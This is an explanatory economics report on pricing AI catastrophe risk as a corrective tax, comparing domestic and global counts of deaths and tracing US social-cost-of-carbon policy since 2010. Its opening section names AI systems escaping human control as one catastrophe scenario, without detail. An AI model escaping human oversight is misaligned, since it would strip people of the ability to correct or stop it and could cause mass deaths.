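# Counting domestic or global deaths in a national tax on AI catastrophe risk

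## How a tax on AI catastrophe risk would be calculated

A tax on AI catastrophe risk would charge AI developers for the chance that their work leads to a disaster that kills very large numbers of people. Researchers consider disasters such as AI systems escaping human control and people using AI to build biological weapons. Economists developed a method for this kind of tax with pollution in mind. They estimate the harm an activity does to outsiders, convert it to a sum of money, and charge that amount. No government appears to have enacted such a tax on AI or published an estimate of the risk's cost, so any figure for the charge is an illustration calculated from published inputs.

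Many of the people killed in an AI catastrophe would live outside the country that set the tax. Its government would have to decide whether to count deaths abroad and how much money to assign to each. Since 2010, the United States has debated whether to count the harm its carbon emissions cause abroad, and its answer has changed with each administration.

### What a corrective tax does

A corrective tax, also called a Pigouvian tax, equals the harm that an activity does to people who are not party to it. Arthur Pigou made the case for such a tax in 1920. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of ways governments could tax the industry, Faivre and Cen (2026) put the ideal rate at the marginal external cost, which is the harm to outsiders from one more unit of the activity.

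Suppose a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, would earn a company $50 million and impose $80 million of expected harm on everyone else. Without a tax, the company would go ahead because it doesn't bear that harm. An $80 million tax would make the run unprofitable, so the company would drop it. If the run would earn $200 million and impose the same harm, the company would pay the tax and go ahead. The tax also gives the company a reason to make the run safer. Safeguards that halved the risk would halve the tax, so the company would gain by adopting them if they cost less than $40 million.

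Most pollution harms a company's neighbours, but human extinction would also kill the owners and staff of the developer that caused it. That gives them some reason to be careful, but a tiny one compared with the total harm. A company with 10,000 owners and employees accounts for roughly one in 800,000 of the world's people, so if it weighs only their lives, it ignores more than 99.999 per cent of the deaths. Lawsuits do little to correct this, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after the worst disasters. Faivre and Cen list catastrophic risk among the harms that developers leave out of their decisions on scaling and release. They also count public fear, and whatever society spends in response to it, as a harm that arises even if no catastrophe happens. A charge based on expected deaths leaves that harm out.

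The economist Albrecht points out in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the logic of taxing harm to outsiders also calls for subsidizing activities that help them. He thinks computing power plausibly benefits outsiders, because companies learn from each other's training runs and early buyers of chips help bring down the price for later ones. That is a fair point about the net tax, but a government that accepted it would still need to calculate the charge for catastrophe risk before subtracting the benefits.

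A carbon tax can charge every emitter the same rate because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. The same may not be true of AI training. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a forum proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data, argues that the first company to train a model at a new level of capability adds a large risk, while those that follow with similar models add less. If so, a flat rate on data or computing power would overcharge the followers and undercharge the leader, and the tax would have to be based on the risk of each training run.

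### Putting a sum of money on a death

Government economists assign a monetary value to deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount a group will pay for a small cut in its risk of death, divided by the number of deaths the cut should prevent. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, so that on average one of them will die. If each would pay $1,400 to remove the hazard, the group would pay $14 million to prevent one death, and the VSL is $14 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency warns in its guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation* that the VSL does not show what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person.

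EPA bases its value of a statistical life on 26 studies. Of these, 21 compare wages with the risk of death on the job, and five use what people say they would pay to reduce their risk of death.

US departments value an averted death slightly differently. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central figure of $14.1 million for deaths averted in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, with later updates) gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts adjust to the year of the analysis. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life*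 (2026) puts the adjusted figure at roughly $11.7 million. The range within HHS matters more than the gap between departments, because the high estimate is more than three times the low one and any charge on AI would have the same spread.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) has also been challenged on political and technical grounds. EPA's guidelines for economic analysis (2024) acknowledge that some of the data behind its VSL are old and may reflect outdated preferences about risk and income. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its 2024 VSL guidance in February and returned to its earlier method, partly because the newer one appeared to inflate benefits. Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that EPA stopped putting money values on avoided health harms in a January 2026 clean-air rule, on the ground that doing so had implied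 more certainty than the evidence warranted. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong* responds that the agency abandoned its own guidelines. A regulator can still issue a rule without pricing deaths, but a corrective tax that counts deaths needs a money value for them to set its rate.

### The formula

A death abroad enters the calculation only if the person who dies has standing, meaning that the analysis counts their gains and losses. A domestic count gives standing only to residents of the taxing country, and a global count gives it to everyone.

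The value of a statistical life (VSL) can also vary with income, since richer people will pay more to reduce a risk. The income elasticity of the VSL is the percentage by which it rises when income rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of 1, a country with half the income has half the VSL. Kearsley assumes an elasticity of 1 when projecting the American VSL forward with American earnings, though EPA applies a single value to all Americans whatever their income. An equity weight is a multiplier that counteracts the income effect by counting a dollar lost by a poor person as more than a dollar lost by a rich one.

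The charge on a training run is then:

Charge = added probability of the event × the sum over countries of (standing weight × expected deaths × value per death), discounted to today

In symbols, C = p × Σ (sᵢ × Dᵢ × Vᵢ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, where p is how much the run raises the probability of the catastrophe and Dᵢ is the number of people in country i who would die if it happened. The standing weight sᵢ is 1 if country i's deaths count in full, 0 if they do not count, and can lie in between. Vᵢ is the value per death, including any equity weight. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ discounts a harm t years ahead at a yearly rate of r.

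In a simple example, the world has two countries. The home country has 1 million people and a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, and the foreign country has 3 million people and a VSL of $2 million. A training run in the home country adds a one-in-a-million chance of an immediate catastrophe that would kill everyone in both countries. The expected toll is one death at home and three abroad.

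| How the government counts | Home deaths | Foreign deaths | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic count | $10 million | nothing | $10 million |
| Global count, foreign deaths at half weight and the foreign VSL | $10 million | $3 million | $13 million |
| Global count, foreign deaths at the foreign VSL | $10 million | $6 million | $16 million |
| Global count, every death at the home VSL | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million |

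All four rows use the same training run and the same risk, one chance in a million. This is also the figure in the base case, where an illustrative training run adds that amount to the probability of an event that kills everyone on Earth. It is a round number that keeps the arithmetic easy, and no one has measured it for a real run.

The dispute over counting domestic or global deaths is only about the standing weight and the value per death. The other terms scale every row of the table equally, so they don't change the ratios between rows. If the true probability is ten times higher, the domestic charge rises from $10 million to $100 million and the largest global charge rises from $40 million to $400 million, which is still four times the domestic charge.

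The probability of catastrophe is the weakest input to the calculation. Faivre and Cen call the probability and expected harm of catastrophe "inherently speculative". *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded. Jones's own baseline is 1 per cent. These figures are for AI as a whole, and estimating a single training run's share of the risk requires further guesswork.

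The discount rate also changes the charge considerably. A harm of $100 ten years away is worth $74 today at 3 per cent a year and $51 at 7 per cent, the two rates in Kearsley's tables, and about $90 at the 1 per cent that Jones uses. Future generations matter even more, because counting the people whom an extinction would prevent from ever living could multiply the charge many times over. Jones sets their value at zero in his baseline to show how far the argument holds when only living people count. Adding them would raise both the domestic and the global count, though not in quite the same proportion if some populations grow faster than others.

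### Where the VSL stops fitting

The VSL measures what people will pay to remove small risks. EPA estimates that its rules typically change each person's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones applies the VSL to a larger risk. At a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than the country's yearly output per head of about $85,000. Jones reasonably explains that the VSL covers the 40 or so years a typical person has left, and that people could spread the payment over a decade or two. But at a 50 per cent risk, the same multiplication gives $5 million a head, which hardly anyone could pay over a lifetime, so it no longer measures what people would pay.

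The base-case risk of one in a million is well within the small end of EPA's range and, at the HHS figure, is worth $14.10 a person. But a thousand such runs in one year would bring the yearly risk to about 1 in 1,000, the top of that range, even though each run looks harmless when a tax office prices it separately.

A second difficulty is that the formula treats a one-in-a-million chance of 100 million people dying together as equal to 100 scattered deaths. Wage studies cannot confirm that the two are equal, because a roofer who takes extra pay for a dangerous job expects the rest of the world to carry on if he dies. EPA has considered a supplement for cancer deaths because of evidence that people pay more to avoid them, perhaps out of dread. If people feel something similar about the end of their society, a tax based on the ordinary VSL is too low whether it counts domestic or global deaths.

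### Where the idea stands in 2026

Jones ends his paper by noting the "huge externalities" of what AI labs do and asking, without answering, whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. His calculations concern how much a society should spend to reduce the risk, not how much one developer should owe. A chip tax would also track risk only loosely, since two training runs on the same hardware can carry very different risks.

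Faivre and Cen, writing in July 2026, come closer to proposing a specific tax. For the dangers of very large models, including catastrophe, they suggest taxing excess or windfall profits, because such taxes reach the firms that gain most from building at that scale. They concede that these taxes do not charge firms for each additional unit of harm. A company that halves its risk and earns the same profit owes the same tax, so it lacks the incentive that a corrective tax is meant to provide. They also discuss lower rates for firms whose systems do well on safety benchmarks, which would restore some of that incentive, but firms would learn to pass the tests without becoming much safer.

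Legislators have meanwhile taken up AI taxes for reasons other than catastrophe risk. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options from data-centre water fees to a robot tax, and none of its 34 headings mentions catastrophe risk. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes congressional progressives' proposals as plans to spread the wealth of the AI boom. Much of the interest is in taxing tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process. The bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would pay for work in construction and care if AI causes mass unemployment. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a similar levy to protect the tax base and living standards. Even writers who consider corrective taxes focus on other harms. The examples in *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) are electricity, carbon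 emissions and the amount of computation.

No bill or official proposal to tax AI catastrophe risk itself had been found by late November 2026, though a minor draft could have been missed. After that month's midterm elections, in which voters backed most local measures to limit data centres, the political momentum was for taxing the centres. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) describes a draft from Senator Ron Wyden for a federal excise tax on their gross revenue, at a rate not yet decided, and a paper from Senator Ruben Gallego that proposes 10 per cent. Wyden will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027, and Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) attributes the draft's prospects to electricity prices, local opposition and the need for revenue. President Trump has threatened "a tremendous tax" on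 American companies that build AI data centres abroad but gave no details, according to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. A tax on data-centre revenue would fall on some of the same companies as a tax on catastrophe risk, but a data centre's revenue is a poor measure of the danger of the models trained in it.

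## What the charge comes to under each way of counting

At a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, the base case's one-in-a-million risk leads to a charge of $10 for each person whose death the government counts in full. About 340 million people live in the United States and about 8.2 billion in the world, so the charge is $3.4 billion if the government counts only domestic deaths and $82 billion if it counts all deaths at the US value. The global charge is about 24 times the domestic one, in proportion to population.

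These illustrative sums use round population figures. Using 345 million Americans and 8.3 billion people worldwide instead would change the results by less than 2 per cent. The sums also leave out discounting, as though the catastrophe would happen immediately after the run.

### A published domestic count

The closest published calculation is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which estimates what the United States should be willing to pay for a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The main estimate counts only American deaths.

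They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they assume that everyone faces the same risk of dying in it. With fewer than 9 billion people alive, each American's chance of dying in one is at least five in nine. They suppose that the package cuts the probability of a global catastrophe over the next decade by one in a thousand. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion.

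The base case involves a risk a thousand times smaller, so the same method would give a charge of $646 million, about a fifth of the $3.4 billion above. Ten years of discounting roughly halves the figure, and the lower VSL and the survivors account for nearly all the rest of the difference. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs to show that the package passes the test anyway. But this fivefold gap between two domestic counts of the same risk is larger than some of the gaps between domestic and global counts below.

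The paper also calculates the $646 billion charge in two other ways that a tax office would have to consider. If the government counts years of life at $100,000 each instead of counting deaths, the charge falls to $412 billion. If it counts only Americans who were already alive in 2025, the charge is about $517 billion, because roughly a fifth of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to people born between 2025 and then.

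### When foreign values follow income

The $82 billion global count values a death in Malawi at what Americans would pay to avoid the same risk. Adjusting for income lowers the value for poorer countries by an amount that depends on the income elasticity of the VSL. Economists disagree about the elasticity, but 1 is a convenient starting value because it simplifies the arithmetic.

Write y for income per head and ε for the elasticity. The value of a death in country i is then:

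Vᵢ = V_US × (yᵢ ÷ y_US)^ε

With an elasticity of 1, the exponent disappears and the charge is:

C = p × Σ (Dᵢ × V_US × yᵢ ÷ y_US)

The probability, the US value and US income per head are the same in every term, so they can move outside the sum:

C = p × V_US × Σ (Dᵢ × yᵢ) ÷ y_US

If everyone dies, Dᵢ is simply the population of country i. Population times income per head is national income, and adding up every country's national income gives world income, Y_world. So:

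C = p × V_US × Y_world ÷ y_US

The calculation needs no country-by-country data. The US domestic count is p × V_US × the US population, so the ratio of the global charge to the domestic one is world income divided by US income.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts both, measuring income by gross domestic product (GDP). Its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives world output for 2026 as $126.3 trillion at market exchange rates. The brokerage Upstox (2026) reports the IMF's figure for the United States, from the same April forecast, as $32.38 trillion, or about $95,200 a head for 340 million people. World output would therefore support about 1.33 billion people at the American average. At $10 each, the charge is $13.3 billion, or 3.9 times the charge under the domestic count.

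The two output figures should come from the same forecast. Combining the outdated $85,000 a head that Jones used in early 2025 with 2026 world output would inflate the charge by 12 per cent. Updating both figures makes almost no difference. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which draws on the IMF's October forecast, gives $32.64 trillion for the United States and just over $128 trillion for the world, so the ratio of world to US output is still about 3.9.

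An elasticity of 1 means that a life is worth the same number of years of income everywhere. Jones puts the American VSL at about 180 years of an average person's consumption. That is about 105 years of output per head. Scroll.in (2026) reports an IMF forecast of $2,812 a head for India, and 105 years of that income comes to about $295,000. In the base case, each Indian then adds 30 cents to the charge and each American adds $10.

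### Why the exchange rate matters

Market exchange rates, the rates at which people trade currencies, understate what incomes buy in poorer countries because haircuts, rent and bus fares cost much less there. Economists correct for this with purchasing power parity (PPP), which converts currencies at the rate that makes the same basket of goods cost the same in both countries.

US output is the same at PPP as at market rates because the dollar is the reference currency. The IMF puts world output at $222.8 trillion at PPP, which is 76 per cent more than at market rates. The income-adjusted charge rises by the same proportion, to $23.4 billion, and its ratio to the domestic count rises from 3.9 to 6.9. That ratio is one divided by the US share of world output, which is about 26 per cent at market rates and about 15 per cent at PPP.

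Suppose prices in some country are a quarter of American ones, and a worker there would give up the local equivalent of $10, at the market exchange rate, to remove a small risk. That money would buy her what $40 buys in the United States. An analyst could correctly record $10 as the number of dollars she could hand over, or $40 as the value, at American prices, of what she would go without.

The choice between market exchange rates and PPP depends on what the charge is for. If the government wants it to equal the sum that would compensate foreigners for the risk, market rates fit, since the government would have to buy their currency at those rates. If it wants to compare foreign sacrifices with American ones, PPP fits better. Nobody has proposed paying the revenue of such a tax to foreigners, which weakens the case for market rates but seems to me too narrow a reason to settle the matter.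 Market rates also have a practical drawback.

The income-adjusted charge depends on exchange rates. If the dollar rose by 10 per cent against every other currency, the charge would fall from $13.3 billion to about $12.4 billion, even though the run would be just as dangerous and the same people would be at risk.

Analysts can also mix the two methods without noticing. When the elasticity is 1, someone who compares incomes at PPP, calculates each country's VSL in its own currency and then converts the result into dollars at market rates will get $13.3 billion again. A tax office that publishes an income-adjusted charge should therefore state which exchange rate it used at each step.

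### Elasticities of 0.5 and 1.5

With any elasticity other than 1, the calculation requires incomes by country or by group, not just world income. The table below uses the World Bank's four income groups but separates the United States from the other high-income countries, which are only about half as rich at market exchange rates. The populations and incomes are round approximations, not the Bank's published figures, but they add up to 8.2 billion people and to the IMF's two totals for world output.

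| Group | Population | Income per head, market rates | Income per head, PPP | Value per death, elasticity 0.5 (market rates) | Value per death, elasticity 1 (market rates) | Value per death, elasticity 1.5 (market rates) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $95,200 | $95,200 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Other high-income | 1.06 billion | $46,500 | $69,000 | $7.0 million | $4.9 million | $3.4 million |
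| Upper-middle-income | 2.8 billion | $12,500 | $27,900 | $3.6 million | $1.3 million | $480,000 |
| Lower-middle-income | 3.2 billion | $2,800 | $11,600 | $1.7 million | $290,000 | $50,000 |
| Low-income | 0.8 billion | $850 | $2,500 | $940,000 | $89,000 | $8,400 |

For the upper-middle-income group, $12,500 divided by $95,200 is 0.131. At an elasticity of 0.5, we take the square root, 0.362, so the value per death is $3.62 million. The base case puts 2,800 expected deaths in this group, which add $10.1 billion to the charge. The other four rows add $17.1 billion, for a total of $27.2 billion, or 8 times the charge under the domestic count.

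At an elasticity of 1.5, the total is $8.5 billion, or 2.5 times the domestic count. With PPP incomes, the total is $40.0 billion at an elasticity of 0.5 and $15.8 billion at 1.5, or 11.8 and 4.6 times the domestic count. The choice of elasticity therefore affects the total more than the choice of exchange rate does over this range.

Elasticity also changes which countries contribute most to the charge. At 0.5 and market rates, upper-middle-income countries, including China, contribute more than any other group. At 1.5, the United States and the other high-income countries account for more than four-fifths of the charge, and the 800 million people in low-income countries add about $7 million in total. That $7 million is based on a value of $8,400 per death, or about ten years of income. This looks too low for people who mostly have decades left to live, so I would treat the results at 1.5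 as a lower bound.

Each group contains both richer and poorer countries, so using group averages makes the charge slightly too high at an elasticity of 0.5 and slightly too low at 1.5. At an elasticity of 1, the errors cancel exactly.

### When the deaths fall in one place

A government could use one world-average value for everyone instead of valuing people differently by country. At an elasticity of 1 and market rates, that value is the US figure multiplied by average world income and divided by US income, or about $1.62 million. Multiplying by 8,200 expected deaths gives $13.3 billion, the same as the income-adjusted total. The totals match because, when everyone dies, each country's share of the deaths equals its share of the population, which is also its weight in the average.

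The two methods give different charges when some countries lose a larger share of their people than others. Suppose a training run adds one chance in a million of an event that kills 10 million people, so the expected toll is ten deaths. The income-adjusted charge is $100 million if all the victims are American, about $890,000 if they all live in a low-income region, and $16.2 million if they are spread across the world in proportion to population. A uniform value set at the world average gives $16.2 million in all three cases, and one set at the US figure gives $100 million.

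Under a US domestic count, the charge depends even more on where the victims live. It is the full $100 million if they are American, about $4 million if they are spread worldwide in proportion to population, and nothing if they live in a low-income region. A developer whose model endangered only people abroad would owe no tax for that risk.

Location matters for very large disasters too. Shulman and Thornley's assumption of equal risk is a reasonable default, but people in rich countries might be better protected against, say, an engineered pathogen. If an event kills 5 billion people and Americans die at the same rate as everyone else, the US domestic count is about $2.1 billion. If Americans die at half that rate, it is about $1 billion. A global count at the US value is $50 billion in both cases, which is 24 times the domestic count in the first case and 48 times in the second.

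### How the charge depends on who levies it

Under a domestic count, the charge for the same run would vary by country. At the US value of $10 million a death, the United States would charge $3.4 billion, the United Kingdom (about 70 million people) $700 million, and India (about 1.48 billion people) $14.8 billion. A country of 400,000 people, roughly the population of Iceland, would charge $4 million for a run that imposes 8,200 expected deaths worldwide.

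The order changes if each country uses its own value for a death. Scaling the US figure to income, with an elasticity of 1 and market exchange rates, gives about $6.4 million for a British death and $295,000 for an Indian one, though either country's agencies may use quite different values. Britain would then charge about $450 million and India about $440 million. The charges are close even though India has 21 times as many people, because they now depend only on national output, which Upstox reports is forecast at $4.26 trillion for Britain and $4.15 trillion for India. At purchasing power parity, the Indian charge would be several times larger.

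The ratio of 3.9 between global and domestic counts applies only to the United States, which has the world's largest economy at market exchange rates. For Britain and India, the income-adjusted global count is about 30 times the domestic count at each country's own value. Counting deaths abroad makes a bigger difference for countries with a smaller share of world output.

If every country charged the run for its own residents' deaths at its own income-adjusted value, the charges would add up to the global figure of $13.3 billion. A run taxed in only one country is charged only that country's share. Shulman and Thornley find the same pattern in public spending. On their cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by one in a thousand is too expensive for the United States alone, but would be worth paying for if a coalition of countries shared the cost.

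### The results in one table

The charges below are illustrative calculations that assume a one-in-a-million chance of the event, a US value of $10 million per death and no discounting. The world-average, British and Indian values use an elasticity of 1, and the British and Indian values also use market rates.

| Way of counting | Everyone dies ($ billion) | 10 million die in the United States ($ million) | 10 million die in a low-income region ($ million) | 10 million die, spread by population ($ million) |
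|---|---|---|---|---|
| US domestic count | 3.4 | 100 | 0 | 4.1 |
| UK domestic count, US value | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| UK domestic count, own value | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Indian domestic count, US value | 14.8 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Indian domestic count, own value | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Global count, uniform US value | 82 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Global count, elasticity 0.5, market rates | 27.2 | 100 | 9.4 | 33.2 |
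| Global count, elasticity 0.5, PPP | 40.0 | 100 | 16.2 | 48.8 |
| Global count, elasticity 1, market rates | 13.3 | 100 | 0.9 | 16.2 |
| Global count, elasticity 1, PPP | 23.4 | 100 | 2.6 | 28.5 |
| Global count, elasticity 1.5, market rates | 8.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 10.4 |
| Global count, elasticity 1.5, PPP | 15.8 | 100 | 0.4 | 19.2 |
| Global count, uniform world-average value, market rates | 13.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
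| Global count, uniform world-average value, PPP | 23.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 28.5 |

At the Department of Health and Human Services' central VSL of $14.1 million, every charge in the table is 41 per cent higher. With its low and high values of $6.6 million and $21.5 million, the base-case charge is between $2.2 billion and $7.3 billion if only US deaths count, and between $54 billion and $176 billion if deaths worldwide count at the US value. These ranges are far enough apart that uncertainty about the VSL does not obscure the difference. With the global count adjusted for income at market rates, the charge is between $8.8 billion and $28.5 billion, and the lower end is only a little above the top of the domestic range. A government that adjusts for income at an elasticity of 1 could therefore change its charge almost as much by revising the VSL as by deciding to count foreign deaths.

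## How the United States has counted carbon damages since 2010

American officials have argued about domestic and global counting mostly over carbon dioxide. A tonne emitted in Ohio warms Bangladesh as well as Ohio, so an agency considering a limit on emissions has to decide whether to count the damage in Bangladesh. Agencies measure damage with the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage from one more tonne. They have used it to judge whether rules on cars, power plants and appliances are worth their cost, but never to set a federal tax. Like the charge on a training run, it depends on an expected harm, a decision about whose harm counts, a set of prices and a discount rate.

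A tonne emitted later does more damage because it enters a warmer world, so each estimate applies to a particular year of emission. The table gives the headline value for a tonne emitted in 2020.

| Date | Headline value | In 2020 dollars | Damage counted | Discount rate | Why the value moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $26 in 2007 dollars | $32 | Global | 3% | First common estimate |
| 2016 | $42 in 2007 dollars | $51 | Global | 3% | Newer models |
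| 2017–2020 | $7 in 2018 dollars | $7 | Domestic | 3%, with 7% as an alternative | Scope |
| 2021 | $51 in 2020 dollars | $51 | Global | 3% | Scope |
| 2023 | $190 in 2020 dollars | $190 | Global | 2% | Discounting (about 2.4 times) and newer models (about 1.6 times) |
| 2025 | None | None | Domestic, unless the law requires more | None | The president withdrew the estimates |

### The global estimate of 2010

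In 2008 a federal appeals court faulted the government for giving no value to cutting carbon emissions when it set fuel-economy standards for light trucks. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely but held that the value was "certainly not zero". In its rule for 2011 models, the Department of Transportation then valued a tonne of carbon dioxide at $2 for damage to the United States and $33 for damage to the world.

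In 2009 the Obama administration convened an interagency working group to replace such figures with one consistent set, which the group published in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, 2025). The group ran three computer models that link emissions to warming and warming to economic loss. In each model it added a small pulse of emissions in a given year, measured the extra damage in every later year, discounted that damage and divided the total by the tonnes in the pulse. It used discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 per cent and treated the 3 per cent result as central.

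The working group counted damage worldwide. It argued that carbon emitted in any country harms all countries and that the United States could not solve the problem by cutting its own emissions alone. It suggested that any agency wanting a domestic figure use 7 to 23 per cent of the global one. The lower end came from one of the three models, which put 7 to 10 per cent of the damage inside the United States. The upper end was the American share of world output at the time, which assumes that every country loses the same fraction of its income. The group called these domestic shares "approximate, provisional, and highly speculative".

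These percentages imply that the global value is about 4 to 14 times the domestic one. In the base case, the ratio of the income-adjusted global charge to the domestic charge is 3.9, at the bottom of that range, because it also comes from the American share of world output. Valuing every death at the US figure gives a ratio of 24, well above anything the working group considered for carbon.

The working group's choice to count global damages was hard to reconcile with Circular A-4, the White House Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version told analysts to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States". Agencies that chose to evaluate effects beyond the border were to report them separately. The circular also set default discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The group departed from it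 on both points, reasoning that climate change was an unusual problem and that 7 per cent was too high for harms to later generations. The economists Ted Gayer and W. Kip Viscusi became the best-known critics of the decision to count global damages.

### The Clean Power Plan in numbers

In 2014 EPA proposed the Clean Power Plan, which would have cut carbon emissions from existing power plants. The agency estimated that in 2030 the plan would produce about $30 billion of climate benefits worldwide and cost $7.3 billion. If the United States received 7 to 23 per cent of those benefits, its share would be $2.1 billion to $6.9 billion. The global climate benefits were therefore about four times the cost, while the domestic ones were $0.4 billion to $5.2 billion less than the cost.

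The plan would also have reduced soot and smog from the same power plants. EPA estimated the combined climate and health benefits at $55 billion to $93 billion a year. Health benefits made up at least $25 billion of that, nearly all of it for Americans. That was more than three times the cost, so the plan would have passed a cost-benefit test even if EPA had ignored benefits to foreigners. A large change in the value of a tonne can leave the result of a yes-or-no test the same, but it always changes a corrective tax, because the rate is proportional to the harm the government counts.

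The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016 and rejected its main legal theory in 2022, on grounds unrelated to the social cost of carbon.

### From $51 to $7

The working group revised its models in 2013 and made smaller corrections afterwards. By its last update, in August 2016, the central value for a tonne emitted in 2020 had risen about 60 per cent, from $26 to $42 in 2007 dollars, or about $51 in 2020 dollars. Scope and discount rates stayed the same, so the whole increase came from the models, which among other changes represented damage from rising seas more explicitly.

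In March 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group, withdrew its estimates and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular. EPA then used similar models and assumptions but counted only domestic damage, and discounted at 3 and 7 per cent. At 3 per cent, it valued the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at about $7, while the comparable global figure was about $50. The change of scope alone cut the value to 14 per cent of the global figure, in the middle of the range for the domestic share that the working group had called speculative.

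EPA's 2019 rule on power plants shows the effect of the discount rate. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the working group's global value at a 3 per cent discount rate was about $57 in 2016 dollars. Excluding foreign damage lowered it to $8, and raising the rate to 7 per cent lowered it further to $1. The Congressional Research Service reports this range of $1 to $8 for the rule. The fall from $57 to $1 therefore came from both changes, which reduced the value by similar factors, though rounding to whole dollars makes the second factor imprecise.

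Discounting affects carbon estimates this much because the damage lasts for centuries. At 3 per cent a year, $1,000 of damage a hundred years away is worth $52 today, and at 7 per cent it is worth about $1. An AI catastrophe could come much sooner. For an event ten years away, moving from 3 to 7 per cent cuts the charge by only about a third, while leaving out foreign deaths cuts it by at least three-quarters under nearly every method in the previous section. Whether to count foreign harm would therefore matter even more in a dispute over an AI tax than it has in the dispute over carbon.

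### $51 again, then $190

President Biden revived the working group in January 2021. It restored the 2016 values as an interim measure and adjusted them for inflation, which gave $51. The increase from $7 came entirely from counting global damages again.

In 2023 EPA published new estimates, with a headline value of $190 a ton, based on recent research and 2017 advice from the National Academies. The estimates still counted global damages, so the increase came from other changes. EPA used discount rates of 1.5, 2 and 2.5 per cent and rebuilt the models of the climate, the economy and the damage, including deaths. The value it placed on a death varied with national income.

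Both sets of estimates include a 2.5 per cent discount rate, so comparing them at that rate helps separate the effect of the new models from that of discounting. For a tonne emitted in 2030, the Congressional Research Service gives $89 in the 2021 estimates and $140 in those of 2023, both at 2.5 per cent and in 2020 dollars, a rise of 57 per cent. For a tonne emitted in 2020, lowering the rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent raised the old headline value of $51 to $76, the new models raised it to about $120, and lowering the rate again to 2 per cent raised it to the new headline value of $190. Discounting therefore multiplied the value by about 2.4 and the new models by about 1.6. This split is rough because the discount rate in EPA's new method also declines over time, so some of the 1.6 is due to discounting.

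OMB revised Circular A-4 in November 2023, lowering the default discount rate to 2 per cent and recommending global estimates for greenhouse gases. Analysis would still ordinarily focus on American citizens and residents, but agencies could include effects on foreigners in the main result in some circumstances, for example where counting them might encourage other countries to control the same harm. This option was not limited to climate, so an agency writing a rule on dangerous AI models in 2024 could have used it to count deaths abroad.

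### The order and the memo of 2025

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy* (2025). He disbanded the working group again, withdrew its estimates and told EPA to issue guidance within 60 days that would consider eliminating the social cost of carbon from federal decisions. In the meantime, agencies that valued emissions had to follow the 2003 circular on discount rates and on "domestic versus international effects", as far as the law allowed. The order also made it US policy to report global effects separately "whenever evaluated". Eleven days later, Trump signed another order telling OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version.

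On its own, Executive Order 14154 would have allowed a return to something like the $7 figure, with a global figure printed beside it. In the order, the president also argued that the social cost of carbon made the American economy uncompetitive and so shifted business to less efficient foreign energy producers, causing "a greater human impact on the environment." This leakage argument gives weight to emissions abroad, which fits oddly with the rest of the order, but the risk that activity will move abroad is a serious objection to any national charge, including one on AI.

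Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025), also known as M-25-27, went further than the order. Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the OMB office that reviews regulations, sent it to agencies on 5 May. He told them to consider greenhouse gases only where their statutes plainly require it, and then to do the minimum. He limited any such consideration to domestic effects, "unless an analysis of extraterritorial impacts is required". He expected the occasions for putting a money value on emissions to be "few to none".

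Clark also told agencies what to do if an appeals court reads a statute as requiring them to quantify or price emissions. They should ask the Department of Justice about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow the court's reading in other cases. Agencies that quantify emissions to comply with a ruling should still not price them.

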